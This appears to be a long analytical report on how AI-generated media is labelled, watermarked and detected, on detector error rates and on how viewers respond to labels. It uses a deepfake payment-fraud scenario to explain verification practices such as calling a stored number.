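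Wrong labels are a more serious worry. The Verge reported that Meta replaced a tag saying AI had made the picture with one saying "AI Info" after photographers complained about labels on work they had only edited in Photoshop. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) describes creators who avoid AI on principle and regard the badge as a "scarlet letter". *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let creators appeal an AI label on human-made work.

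YouTube has since let creators correct a label that its detection system applied, so a dishonest uploader can presumably remove an accurate one. YouTube makes the label permanent if the file has C2PA metadata showing that AI generated all of it, or if the creator used YouTube's own AI tools. A fraudster who strips the credential from the director's clip could therefore remove a label that the detection system applied.

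Complaints can make a platform too cautious about adding labels. Suppose a classifier gives a probability *p* that a video is AI-made, a correct label brings a benefit *b*, and a wrong label does harm *h*. Adding the label is worthwhile if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, which means *p* must exceed *h*/(*b* + *h*). If, for illustration, the benefit to everyone affected is 4 and the harm is 1, the threshold is 20%. If the platform itself gains only 0.25 from a correct label but bears all the harm of a wrong one, its threshold rises to 80%.

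The platform may well get little of the benefit from labelling. If a label stops an engineering firm's accounts employee from paying a deposit to a fraudster, the firm keeps its money and the social network earns nothing. Preserving a credential likewise mostly helps whoever receives the file next. Wrong labels are also easier to notice than missing ones. A photographer whose picture is wrongly labelled knows about it and complains, whereas someone fooled by an unlabelled fake may never learn that it carried a mark.

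Labels may also reduce a platform's audience. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which engagement fell when content had an AI label, and note that this could discourage disclosure. YouTube says that a label alone does not affect whether it recommends a video or lets it earn money, but viewers may still scroll past labelled videos. Meta also had a stake in popular content, since the page that posted the Haifa video was eligible to earn money through one of the company's programmes.

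Caution about wrong labels is a reasonable explanation for setting a classifier's threshold high, but a poor one for ignoring a valid credential in which OpenAI or Google states that its system generated the whole file. In that case *p* is close to 1, so even a small benefit justifies the label. In most of the misses in the March audit, the generator had recorded the AI origin and the platform did not act on it. These misses look more like unfinished work than a considered trade-off, and new legal duties in several jurisdictions give platforms another reason to finish it.

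The platforms report progress. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Meta says it has partly implemented three of the Board's recommendations and is exploring stronger credentials and watermarks. TikTok reported 1.3 billion labelled videos in November 2025. In July 2026, C2PA (2026) put the total at over 3 billion items and announced that TikTok had joined its steering committee. *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (The News International, 2026) reports that TikTok would also test new tools against accounts that spread AI-made spam about subjects such as politics and health.

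The three billion figure is weak evidence because it includes labels that creators added, and TikTok did not say how many AI-made items went unlabelled. A seat on the committee is also weak evidence, since Meta already had one when Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. About two months after TikTok's appointment to the committee, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded an image and a video from OpenAI to TikTok, both with valid credentials, and TikTok labelled neither.

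## Detection tools that someone must decide to use

If the social network shows no label on the director's clip, the accounts employee can still upload it to a detection tool. But the employee has to become suspicious first, know that such tools exist, choose one and interpret the result, while under pressure from an email to pay that day.

Many people do run such checks. According to Google's own figures, reported by Rijo (2026) in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, people had checked files in its Gemini app 50 million times by May 2026, and by October they were making about a million requests a day. By May, Google's watermark was in more than 100 billion images and videos, so there was at most one Gemini check for every 2,000 marked items. Most AI pictures don't need checking, so the ratio is less worrying than it sounds. It would be more useful to know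 how many people who are about to act on a fake check it first, but the figures don't show that or how many checks found a watermark.

### Looking for one company's mark

Suppose the employee chooses SynthID Detector, a website that looks for Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark. Google opened the site to everyone in October 2026. For more than a year before that, only selected testers could use it, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026).

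The employee signs in and uploads the clip. If the site finds the watermark, it shows which segments contain it. An AI model using SynthID probably generated or edited at least those segments. This is a good reason to hold the payment, but it doesn't prove fraud, since the firm's communications staff might have used an AI tool on a genuine recording.

If the site finds no watermark, the employee learns little, as with any missing mark. Google says on the site, "This is not a general AI detector".

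The employee could instead upload the clip to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI made it. Google's sample answer reports a SynthID watermark in the audio between 10 and 20 seconds and none in the picture. Gemini also "uses its own reasoning" to write its reply, which is a drawback because the reply can mix a watermark reading, which is rarely wrong when positive, with the chatbot's own assessment of the video. The employee should look for the sentence about SynthID and give the rest much less weight.

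OpenAI's tool can mislead in a different way. *Content provenance*, OpenAI's guide for developers, explains that the tool reports separately on an image's content credential and its watermark. It reports the credential as "detected" only if the manifest is valid, names OpenAI as the issuer and records that AI generated the image. The tool therefore reports "not_detected" for the credential of an image from another company's generator, even if that credential is valid and discloses the use of AI. Other fields in the result may still describe the credential, but a hurried reader could easily miss them.

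### Why one query is often not enough

The employee doesn't know which generator the fraudster used, so they don't know which company's tool to try. A European Broadcasting Union guide for journalists describes separate detectors from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Each is built around its owner's products and has its own upload limits. OpenAI's could not check video, so journalists were uploading screenshots of individual frames. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal. Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

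A careful verifier might therefore upload the same clip four times. Even if all four checks found no mark, the clip could still have come from one of the many generators that don't add one.

Shared detectors reduce this work. SynthID Detector now recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as joining soon. Weatherbed's *Google is trying to make deepfake detection more accessible for everyone* reports that Gemini can also check for content credentials, so one upload can cover both kinds of mark. For businesses, Google has launched a programming interface meant to spot content from its own and other popular models. Search Engine Journal's *Google Brings AI Content Verification To Search* reports that only a group of trusted partners had access at first. Platforms with access to a detector like this could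 recognise many companies' marks without negotiating with each company.

Sharing also gives one company a lot of control. In May 2026 Google DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli told Weatherbed that Google had scrapped its separate SynthID portal. Five months later he announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) that the portal was open to everyone. Verifiers were lucky that Google reversed that decision, because otherwise they would have needed other companies' tools or Google's other products to check for those companies' SynthID marks.

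### Classifiers that estimate from the content

The employee could use a classifier without guessing which company's generator made the clip, because classifiers don't need a mark. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, for example, looks for statistical traces that AI generators often leave in video. The user uploads a file and gets a score for each frame and an overall probability that the video is synthetic. Nvidia built it for broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators, though anyone can try a demo. The EBU had mixed results with it.

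Someone then has to decide how high a score must be to trigger an alarm. A lower threshold raises both the tool's *sensitivity*, the share of fakes that it flags, and its *false-positive rate*, the share of genuine items that it flags by mistake.

A classifier learns to recognise traces in its training examples, and a new generator may not leave those traces. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a review of the field, calls this the central open challenge. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) measured the problem using the detectors that existed when each generator came out. The best of these reached 99.5% accuracy on generators from 2022 but only 76% on those from 2026.

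*LAION-Mobile* (2026) reports much worse results. It tested 12 detectors on 10,000 recent images, of which 6,390 were fake. When each detector was allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the genuine images, none caught more than 13.5% of the fakes. At a 1% false-positive rate, none caught more than 3.8%. Five detectors did worse than chance, tending to score genuine images as more suspicious than fakes. A faulty setup is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers had first reproduced many of the detectors' published results on older images.

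These were research detectors, and a company that keeps retraining its product on new generators may do considerably better. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. The researchers tested detectors from universities, governments and companies on political deepfakes that people had shared on social media since 2018, and the university and government detectors did relatively poorly. They point out that most detectors are trained on synthetic data made under laboratory conditions, which differs from what circulates online.

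### How many alarms are false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. In a hypothetical example, someone uses a tool with 95% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate on 1,000 videos, of which 10 are fake. On average, the tool would flag 9 or 10 of the fakes and about 20 real videos.

- The tool flags 95% of the 10 fakes, or 9.5 on average.
- It also flags 2% of the 990 genuine videos, or 19.8.
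- That makes 29.3 alarms, of which 19.8 are false, or about 68%.

Because genuine videos outnumber fakes 99 to 1, about two thirds of the alarms are false, even though the tool wrongly flags only 2% of genuine videos.

Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 videos are fake. The tool correctly flags 475 of them and wrongly flags 10 of the 500 genuine ones. Only 10 of the 485 alarms, about 2%, are false. But the tool misses 25 fakes, so about 5% of the videos it passes are fake, compared with 0.05% in the first case.

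In general, if *p* is the share of items that are fake, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, the probability that a flagged item is fake is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The table also applies this formula to measured rates. The SynthID figures, which Rijo reports, come from an October 2025 paper by Google DeepMind's own researchers about an image watermark for partner companies. The researchers measured sensitivity under the worst edits in their test. In the SynthID row, a "fake" means an image carrying the watermark, because the detector can find only those.

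| Detector | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | False share of alarms, 10 fakes in 1,000 | False share of alarms, 500 fakes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative tool | 95% | 2% | 68% | 2% |
| Best result in *LAION-Mobile*, looser threshold | 13.5% | 5% | 97% | 27% |
| Best result in *LAION-Mobile*, stricter threshold | 3.8% | 1% | 96% | 21% |
| SynthID image watermark for partners | 99.72% | 0.1% | 9% | 0.1% |

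The watermark detector is far better on images that carry the watermark. But if only 4 of the 10 fakes carried it, the detector would miss the other 6, however well it worked.

How far an alarm can be trusted also depends on what people choose to upload. A platform that scans every video checks many genuine items and few fakes. A fact-checker who submits only suspicious clips may submit a higher proportion of fakes, which would make an alarm from the same tool much more likely to be correct. However, the most convincing fakes may not arouse suspicion and so may never reach the detector.

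If the accounts employee thought the director's clip was equally likely to be real or fake, an alarm from the illustrative tool would raise the probability of a fake to about 98%, and a clean result would lower it to about 5%. With the best *LAION-Mobile* detector at the looser threshold, an alarm would raise it to only 73% and a clean result would lower it to only 48%, so the employee would be better off telephoning the director.

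Using several classifiers can make false alarms more common. If five classifiers each had a 2% false-positive rate and made their errors independently, a genuine video would set off at least one of them almost 10% of the time. Requiring two classifiers to agree would avoid most of those alarms, but more fakes would go undetected.

### Claude's text mark

Text is harder to mark than pictures because copying it into an email leaves behind the credential attached to the file. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced that it would watermark Claude's text through its choice of words to comply with the EU's AI Act.

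Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of one Google DeepMind published in 2024. Claude writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well, such as "overcast" or "grey" to describe the weather. Normally a random number decides between them. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words decide instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can test whether they fit the pattern the key would produce.

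The test works only if the text has enough places where the model could have chosen between several words. Short passages have few such places, and so do statements of fact and computer code, where often only one word or symbol is right. A positive result shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. Other companies' models use different keys or methods, so a verifier who suspects AI writing may have to query several companies here too.

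Anthropic applies Claude's text watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to one region, and has since extended it to many older models. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, anyone can use a free tool to read the credentials on files that Claude makes, but most people cannot check text for the watermark because the detector is in private preview. Eligible users include regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses that must check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, notes that AI companies generally tightly control text detectors and their keys.

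OpenAI adds its own text watermark to ChatGPT's output in the EU, and business customers elsewhere can switch it on. In OpenAI's tests across 24 languages, at a 1% false-positive rate, the detector found the mark in between 42.2% (Romanian) and 69.0% (Spanish) of watermarked texts. OpenAI then strengthened the signal in the weaker languages. At the original Romanian rate, a university that checked 1,000 texts, 10 of them watermarked, would find about four of the 10 and wrongly flag about ten others. If it disciplined students on that basis, most of those punished would not have submitted watermarked text.

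Anthropic's announcement drew two main complaints. John Gruber argued on his blog Daring Fireball, in *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’ Without Explaining How Claude Marks* (2026), that a writing tool should choose the best words it can and not "corrupt its output" for the sake of a watermark. Anthropic answers that the watermark only affects choices that would otherwise have been made at random. It also cites Google's test on live Gemini traffic, which found no significant difference in users' ratings. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's transparency code, says quality suffers only in very short texts. The code exempts outputs of fewer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The evidence seems to favour Anthropic on this point.

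The other complaint, about what readers will infer from the mark, is harder to answer. Mike Masnick, who writes the blog Techdirt, objects that a signal meaning only "some AI was used on this" groups people writing in a second language and some disabled people with those who misuse AI. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that drafts its own release and asks Claude to clean up or translate it. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, argues that firm rules will be hard to apply because there are many gradations between purely human and purely machine writing.

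Lilian Edwards, a scholar of technology law, defends Anthropic in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026). She writes that Anthropic has been open about what the mark means, and that readers' wrong assumptions are a problem of social norms. She adds that a mark reserved for entirely AI-written text would be almost useless for alerting readers. She advises anyone whose reputation a Claude watermark would destroy to avoid using Claude for any part of the work.

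That advice is easier to follow for a novelist than for someone who needs help writing in English. The severity of the harm depends largely on the kind of help. If Claude only corrects grammar, nearly all the words remain the writer's, and the mark will often be too faint to detect. In a translation, Claude chooses every word, so a paper that a researcher writes in Romanian and has Claude translate will carry the mark as fully as a paper that Claude invented. Anthropic concedes that the watermark cannot separate "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". The complaint is valid for translation and heavy editing, and better detection would not help, because Claude did choose the words. Whoever receives the result has to ask how the writer used Claude.

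### Who should be able to run a check

An open detector also helps people who want to defeat it. Someone with a marked picture can keep cropping or blurring it slightly and uploading it until the detector no longer finds the mark. Without access to a detector, they have to guess how much editing is enough, and may stop too early or ruin the picture.

Google and OpenAI try to help verifiers without making detection too easy to evade. Google limits daily use of its public site and bans automated bulk checks. OpenAI limits how many requests a customer can send and forbids repeated queries meant to remove or evade a watermark. Edwards notes that the EU's code of practice encourages such limits, and that California's transparency law requires a free detection tool.

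Query limits work better against someone who needs thousands of queries to learn how a watermark behaves than against a fraudster with one clip, who may need only a handful. They can also hinder defenders. OpenAI offers higher limits for work such as newsroom verification, fact-checking, research and regulatory oversight, but excludes commercial fraud prevention. The engineering firm's bank could therefore run occasional checks under the ordinary limits, but could not get higher limits to screen suspicious files for its customers.

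Checking a file can also expose the person who checks it. Masnick quotes a warning from the human rights group WITNESS that verification can create a record of someone's behaviour without their knowledge. Google deletes uploads after returning a result but keeps a short code derived from each file for 24 hours. OpenAI does not store uploaded files unless the law requires it. An employee with a confidential video, or a journalist protecting a source, still has to trust the company with the file.

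For pictures, video and audio, open access seems worth the risk. The accounts employee needs an answer within minutes and cannot wait for a company to approve an application. A fraudster who wants to avoid the watermark can switch to a generator that doesn't add one.

The case for restricting text detectors is stronger, because a false or misunderstood result can damage an innocent writer. But restriction doesn't prevent evasion. The developer Guillaume Meyer has already released a tool that he says removes Claude's mark, and anyone can ask another model to paraphrase a passage. Restriction also leaves writers unable to check accusations against them. Under Anthropic's current rules, a university can apply for access to the detector, but a student it accuses cannot run the same test on the essay.

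## What people do when they see a label

Even if the social network labels the director's clip correctly, the accounts employee still has to notice the label, understand it, trust the clip less and hold the payment. Most experiments measure only the change in belief, and many put the label where participants could hardly miss it.

### Noticing the label

In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) asked 2,870 UK adults to read a real news article about protests in California. Some saw the original press photograph, with or without the agency's credit. Others saw a closely matched AI image, with or without a caption saying that AI had generated it. The researchers did not tell participants beforehand that the picture might be AI-made, so they had no particular reason to look for a label.

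Readers spent an average of more than 90 seconds on the page. When the researchers later asked whether the image was AI-generated, 51.6% of those who saw the AI image with a caption said yes, compared with 45.8% of those who saw it without one.

A rough calculation suggests that few readers took in the caption. Suppose everyone who took it in answered yes, and everyone else answered like the readers who had no caption. If *n* is the share who took it in, 45.8% + *n* × 54.2% = 51.6%, so *n* is about 11%. With roughly 700 readers in each group, sampling error means the share could be anywhere from about 1% to 20%. Some readers may also have seen the caption but forgotten it before the question. The share could be higher on TikTok, where a label is more conspicuous than a caption under a news picture, but people probably also give each video less attention.

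Surveys usually make labels easier to notice than they are on real platforms. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each participant a single post with a small banner under the picture, and some participants still wrote that they had missed the banner at first. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) displayed a warning by itself for at least five seconds before a video began. They acknowledge that real labels are often subtle and may have less effect.

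### What viewers take the label to mean

A label can describe how someone made the content ("AI-generated") or warn that it may mislead. Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two kinds in two experiments with 7,579 Americans, using AI images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Participants found "AI-generated" much more helpful than "misleading" for understanding how the image was made. They also said the "AI-generated" label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the post was true, which the label doesn't address.

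The same thing happens with text. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments on this label with 4,976 people in the US and UK. Participants rated labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. But they did not equate "AI-generated" with "false". Altay and Gilardi's explanation is that people assume AI did all the work. One reader in the protest study made that assumption, taking the caption under the picture to mean that AI had written the article too.

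The wording of a label also affects what people infer from it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarizes earlier research in which people correctly connected "AI generated" with AI content but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. A platform that applied "manipulated" to every AI-edited holiday picture would therefore suggest to viewers that many honest users meant to deceive them.

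Content credentials are harder to understand because they contain more information. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) describes an online experiment in which 595 people in the US and UK saw provenance records alongside social media posts. The records often made people doubt deceptive pictures, particularly when a record showed that a picture combined several images. However, participants confused the credibility of the record with that of the picture. Golaszewski and colleagues partly blame C2PA's advocates, whose promotional material has sometimes implied that credentials establish authenticity.

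### How far a label lowers belief

People who read a label usually believe the post's claim a little less. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). If the answers follow a bell curve, that moves the average viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th. The label "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

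In *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan found that the label "AI-generated" produced a reduction of 0.27 standard deviations among 877 German Instagram users. Participants scrolled through 12 imitation Instagram posts, half of them genuine photographs, which is closer to a real feed. The label "misleading" worked no better. The researchers suggest that people treat any label as a general sign to be careful.

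In an experiment with just over 400 participants, covered by The Debrief, an AI label on posts about science made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less so. The study is smaller than several that point the other way, but it is a reason not to assume that labels lower belief for every kind of content.

Evidence about video is more relevant to the director's clip. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made deepfakes of a fictional local official confessing to a bribe and a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. They also filmed actors giving the same confessions. Before the video, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read that this particular video was a deepfake. The table shows the share who thought the person guilty and cited the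 video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, real | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

The specific warning cut reliance on the bribe deepfake by almost half, but warned viewers still judged the official guilty more often than a comparison group that watched a version in which noise covered the incriminating words. Only 10.4% of that group judged the official guilty, and a viewer who knows the confession is fake has no more evidence than they had. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the gap. In an earlier experiment with 175 people, 52 of those who were warned agreed that the video was fake, and 28 of the 52 still used it to conclude that the official was guilty.

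Clark and Lewandowsky admit they can't rule out a less worrying explanation. The official did not exist, so participants may have treated the video as part of a story and, with nothing else to go on, reasonably guessed that the story was about a corrupt official. The groups in the table were also small, with 34 to 60 people each.

Spearing and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, used larger samples but still tested a fictional case. In two experiments with 1,250 people each, a deepfake witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. In the first, the warning accounted for about 27% of the variation in how fake people thought the video was, but only about 13% of the variation in how guilty they thought the politician was. In the second, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. That information and the warning together removed only about half of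 the video's influence. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports a further study in which fact-checks did not fully repair a politician's reputation. The exact size of the effect outside these made-up cases is uncertain, but in these experiments warnings consistently weakened a deepfake's influence without eliminating it.

Labeling a written argument as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that the messages moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average.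 Most participants believed the labels, but the messages were just as persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes a similar pattern for an article about a policy proposal. The label reduced readers' interest in the policy but had no significant effect on their support for it.

### From belief to action

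People who believe a post less don't necessarily treat it differently. In both of Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post, or look for more information about it. In the first experiment, the labels that did not mention AI made people less likely to say they would share the post, like it or look for more information. People's real behaviour may differ from these stated intentions.

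Adena and colleagues measured something closer to real behaviour by offering readers the news outlet's weekly newsletter. Sign-ups ranged from 36.5% to 39.3% across the four groups, and neither the AI image nor its caption had a significant effect. This isn't surprising if the caption reached only about one reader in nine.

Readers who thought the picture was AI-made were roughly 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, whether or not they were right. The researchers conclude that AI images attract readers who don't recognise them but put off those who do. This goes further than the evidence, because the study did not randomly assign readers' beliefs, and people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its pictures. Among readers with the same belief, the real photograph and the AI image produced similar sign-up rates.

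Evidence from ordinary browsing is much scarcer. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a study of AI content on TikTok and Instagram, found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok. Nobody had directed these users' attention to the labels. But creators add many of the labels themselves, and those who do may make different kinds of posts from those who don't, so the result can't show that labelling a given post would leave its engagement unchanged. Other studies have found that labels reduce engagement.

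None of these experiments asked anyone to make a payment. For the accounts employee, the useful action is to make a phone call. A label that lowers belief by a fraction of a standard deviation might prompt a call from someone who was already uneasy, but it seems unlikely to stop someone who was about to pay without hesitation.

### Trust in whatever has no label

Labels can also change how people see the posts around them. In a study of fact-checking warnings on news headlines, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried a warning, people became slightly more likely to believe headlines without one. They called this the "implied truth effect". On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered belief in marked headlines by 0.032 and raised belief in unmarked ones by 0.011. More prominent warnings increased both effects. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence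 That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the implied truth effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

When a platform labels some AI-made posts, it is rational to trust unlabelled posts slightly more. Suppose a viewer thinks that 20% of posts are AI-made and the platform labels a third of those. The chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made is then about 14%. Viewers go wrong when they overestimate the share of AI posts that the platform labels. A viewer who thinks it labels 90% of them would put the chance at only about 2%.

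Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether AI labels affect trust in unlabelled images by labelling three of the six AI images that each participant saw. People who had seen labels rated unlabelled images as more authentic by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.057 standard deviations), about a fifth of the size of the labels' direct effect. The estimated increase was larger for genuine photographs (0.024) than for unlabelled AI images (0.011, not statistically significant), but the study was too small to establish that difference. If the difference is real, much of the spillover is beneficial, because it increases trust in genuine photographs.

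These figures give a rough estimate of the share of AI posts a platform must label before the benefit outweighs the side effect. If it labels a share *c* of them, the labels lower average belief in AI posts by *c* × 0.091 and the side effect raises it by (1 − *c*) × 0.019. The break-even point is about 17%, or about 26% with Pennycook and colleagues' figures for headlines. Platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in ordinary posts, so on this estimate labelling still does more good than harm. The calculation assumes that the side effect stays the same size however many posts the platform labels, but it would probably shrink if people rarely saw a label.

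Average effects also don't show who benefits from labels. A fraudster who strips the marks from the director's clip gets the extra trust, while an advertising agency that discloses its use of AI gets the suspicion. Labels may also help people who deceive without using AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI labels made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI pictures. The human-made pictures were correctly left unlabelled, but people took the missing label as support for the claim.

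Pennycook and colleagues found that marking other headlines as "verified" removed the implied truth effect, because an unmarked headline no longer looked as if someone had checked it. Credentials on genuine photographs might do the same for pictures. But in the protest study, adding the agency's name under the real photograph lowered the share of readers who thought it was AI-made only from 47.2% to 42.9%, which suggests that the credit would have to be prominent.

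### Spotting fakes without help

A viewer who sees an unlabelled clip has to judge it from how it looks and sounds. In the protest study, 45.8% of readers called the unlabelled AI image AI-made and 47.2% said the same of the uncredited real photograph, so they could not tell the two apart. The test used only one pair of pictures, chosen to look alike, and readers had to answer yes or no even if they were unsure.

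Results were hardly better in video tests that predate the newest generators. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, describes a UK experiment in which 21.6% of participants picked the one deepfake out of five videos, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, cites research in which people did no better than chance and overestimated their ability.

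People can detect fakes more accurately under some conditions. Spearing and colleagues cite about 70% accuracy for fake speech in a standard accent. Their own British participants were more suspicious of a deepfake with a British accent than of one with an Indian accent, perhaps because small errors are easier to hear in familiar speech. Clark and Lewandowsky cite studies in which groups of people outperformed computer models on some videos, and others in which people did worse on a phone-sized screen.

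None of these tests used the generators of 2026, so they can't show how much further people's ability to detect AI-generated content has fallen. Readers could already barely tell real still images from matched generated ones. They could still detect some generated video and speech, but largely by noticing visible or audible flaws, which newer systems produce less often.

Better fakes could also make labels less effective. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, most people who received a specific warning and agreed that the video was fake cited something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, as a reason. Fewer than half mentioned the warning. The warning may have prompted them to look for flaws, which then convinced them. If a clip has no visible flaws, some viewers may decide that the label is wrong.

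### Dismissing real evidence

Growing awareness of fakes also helps people who want to deny something real. Suppose a genuine recording shows the engineering firm's director agreeing to a bribe, and the director says AI made it. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron called the advantage from such a lie the "liar's dividend".

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician and then read an invented response from that politician. Some responses stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and others blamed political opponents to rally supporters. Both kinds raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did, and at least as much as a plain denial.

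The politician's lie worked mainly against written reports of the scandal. It largely failed when participants saw video, though blaming opponents had some effect in one experiment. The false claims did not reduce trust in the media generally, and evidence was mixed on whether they made people doubt the scandal itself. Some supporters may simply have wanted a reason to stay loyal. In a separate experiment by the same team, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain.

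The resistance of video is reassuring, but these experiments finished before the end of 2023, when convincing fake video was much harder to make. In the protest study two years later, almost half the readers thought a genuine press photograph was AI-made. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment is a more direct test, because some participants watched a real confession after reading that it was a deepfake. Reliance on the bribe video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%, but reliance on the other video hardly fell. Most viewers still believed what they saw despite the warning, which appeared to come from the platform. A platform has less obvious reason to lie than an accused politician.

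A platform that wrongly labels genuine footage could therefore help a liar more than the liar's own denial. General warnings that deepfakes exist carry a similar risk. In the bribe experiment, such a warning did not make people more likely to think that the video was fake, but it made them less willing to rely on either version. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against these warnings.

General suspicion can have a useful effect if people have a reliable source to turn to. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* reports a field experiment by Campante, Durante and colleagues with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, some of whom were shown how hard it is to distinguish real images from AI-made ones. These readers' trust in news, including the newspaper, fell by 0.1 standard deviations. Yet their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5% soon afterwards, and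 their subscriber retention was 1.1% higher after five months. Unlike most of the label experiments, this one tracked what people did when they returned to ordinary reading.

### Whether informing people is enough

Supporters of labels can reply that labels are meant only to tell people how content was made, not to persuade them. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that, if so, a label's small effect on behaviour may be desirable. Many AI pictures are jokes or illustrations, and a label that stopped people from enjoying them would do harm.

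This reply works well for arguments and entertainment. An argument for paying student athletes is no worse because an AI wrote it, so the readers in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment had no obvious reason to change their minds. But the reply is weak when a video serves as evidence. The confession matters only if the official really made it, and the clip of the director matters to the employee only if it shows the director. Someone who understands the label should stop relying on such a video, but many warned viewers did not. A label also has to reach people to inform them, and the caption in the protest study mostly didn't.

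A few attentive viewers could also warn everyone else, at least on popular posts. If 100,000 people watch a labelled video, 11% take in the label, and one in a thousand of those leaves a warning in the comments, the video gets 11 warnings. Wittenberg and colleagues found no sign that an AI label makes people more likely to comment, but with an audience that large, only a very small share would have to.

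The warnings then help only if other people read them or the platform responds to them. Even several user reports may not lead to a human review, as with the fake Haifa video. Early viewers will have watched the video before any comment appears, and may never return to see one. The employee who receives the director's clip by email is in an even worse position. Other people may have seen the post, but probably only the employee has been asked to pay a deposit because of it.

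## Targets who must check or patch before an attack succeeds

The accounts employee can at least check the email asking for the deposit, but the owner of a computer with a security flaw may get no such prompt before an attack and may not know the flaw exists.

### Call-backs, code words and second approvals

An employee can check a request that appears to come from a director by calling the director on a number the firm stored before the request came in. This works because the employee chooses which number to call. A number given in the email may connect to the fraudster, and an incoming call isn't a substitute, even if the screen shows the director's number, because callers can fake that. Calling the stored number works equally well against a forged email, a cloned voice and a deepfake video, because none of these gives the fraudster control of the director's phone. It fails if the fraudster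 has taken over the director's phone number or has already tricked someone into changing the stored one.

The bigger risk is probably that the employee never makes the call. The fraudster can say that the purchase is secret, the deposit is due within the hour and the director is about to board a flight. Calling anyway can feel like accusing a superior of lying. A firm can remove much of this awkwardness by requiring a call before every large payment and every payment to a new account. It also has to hold the payment if the director doesn't answer, because otherwise the fraudster can pick a time when the director is unreachable.

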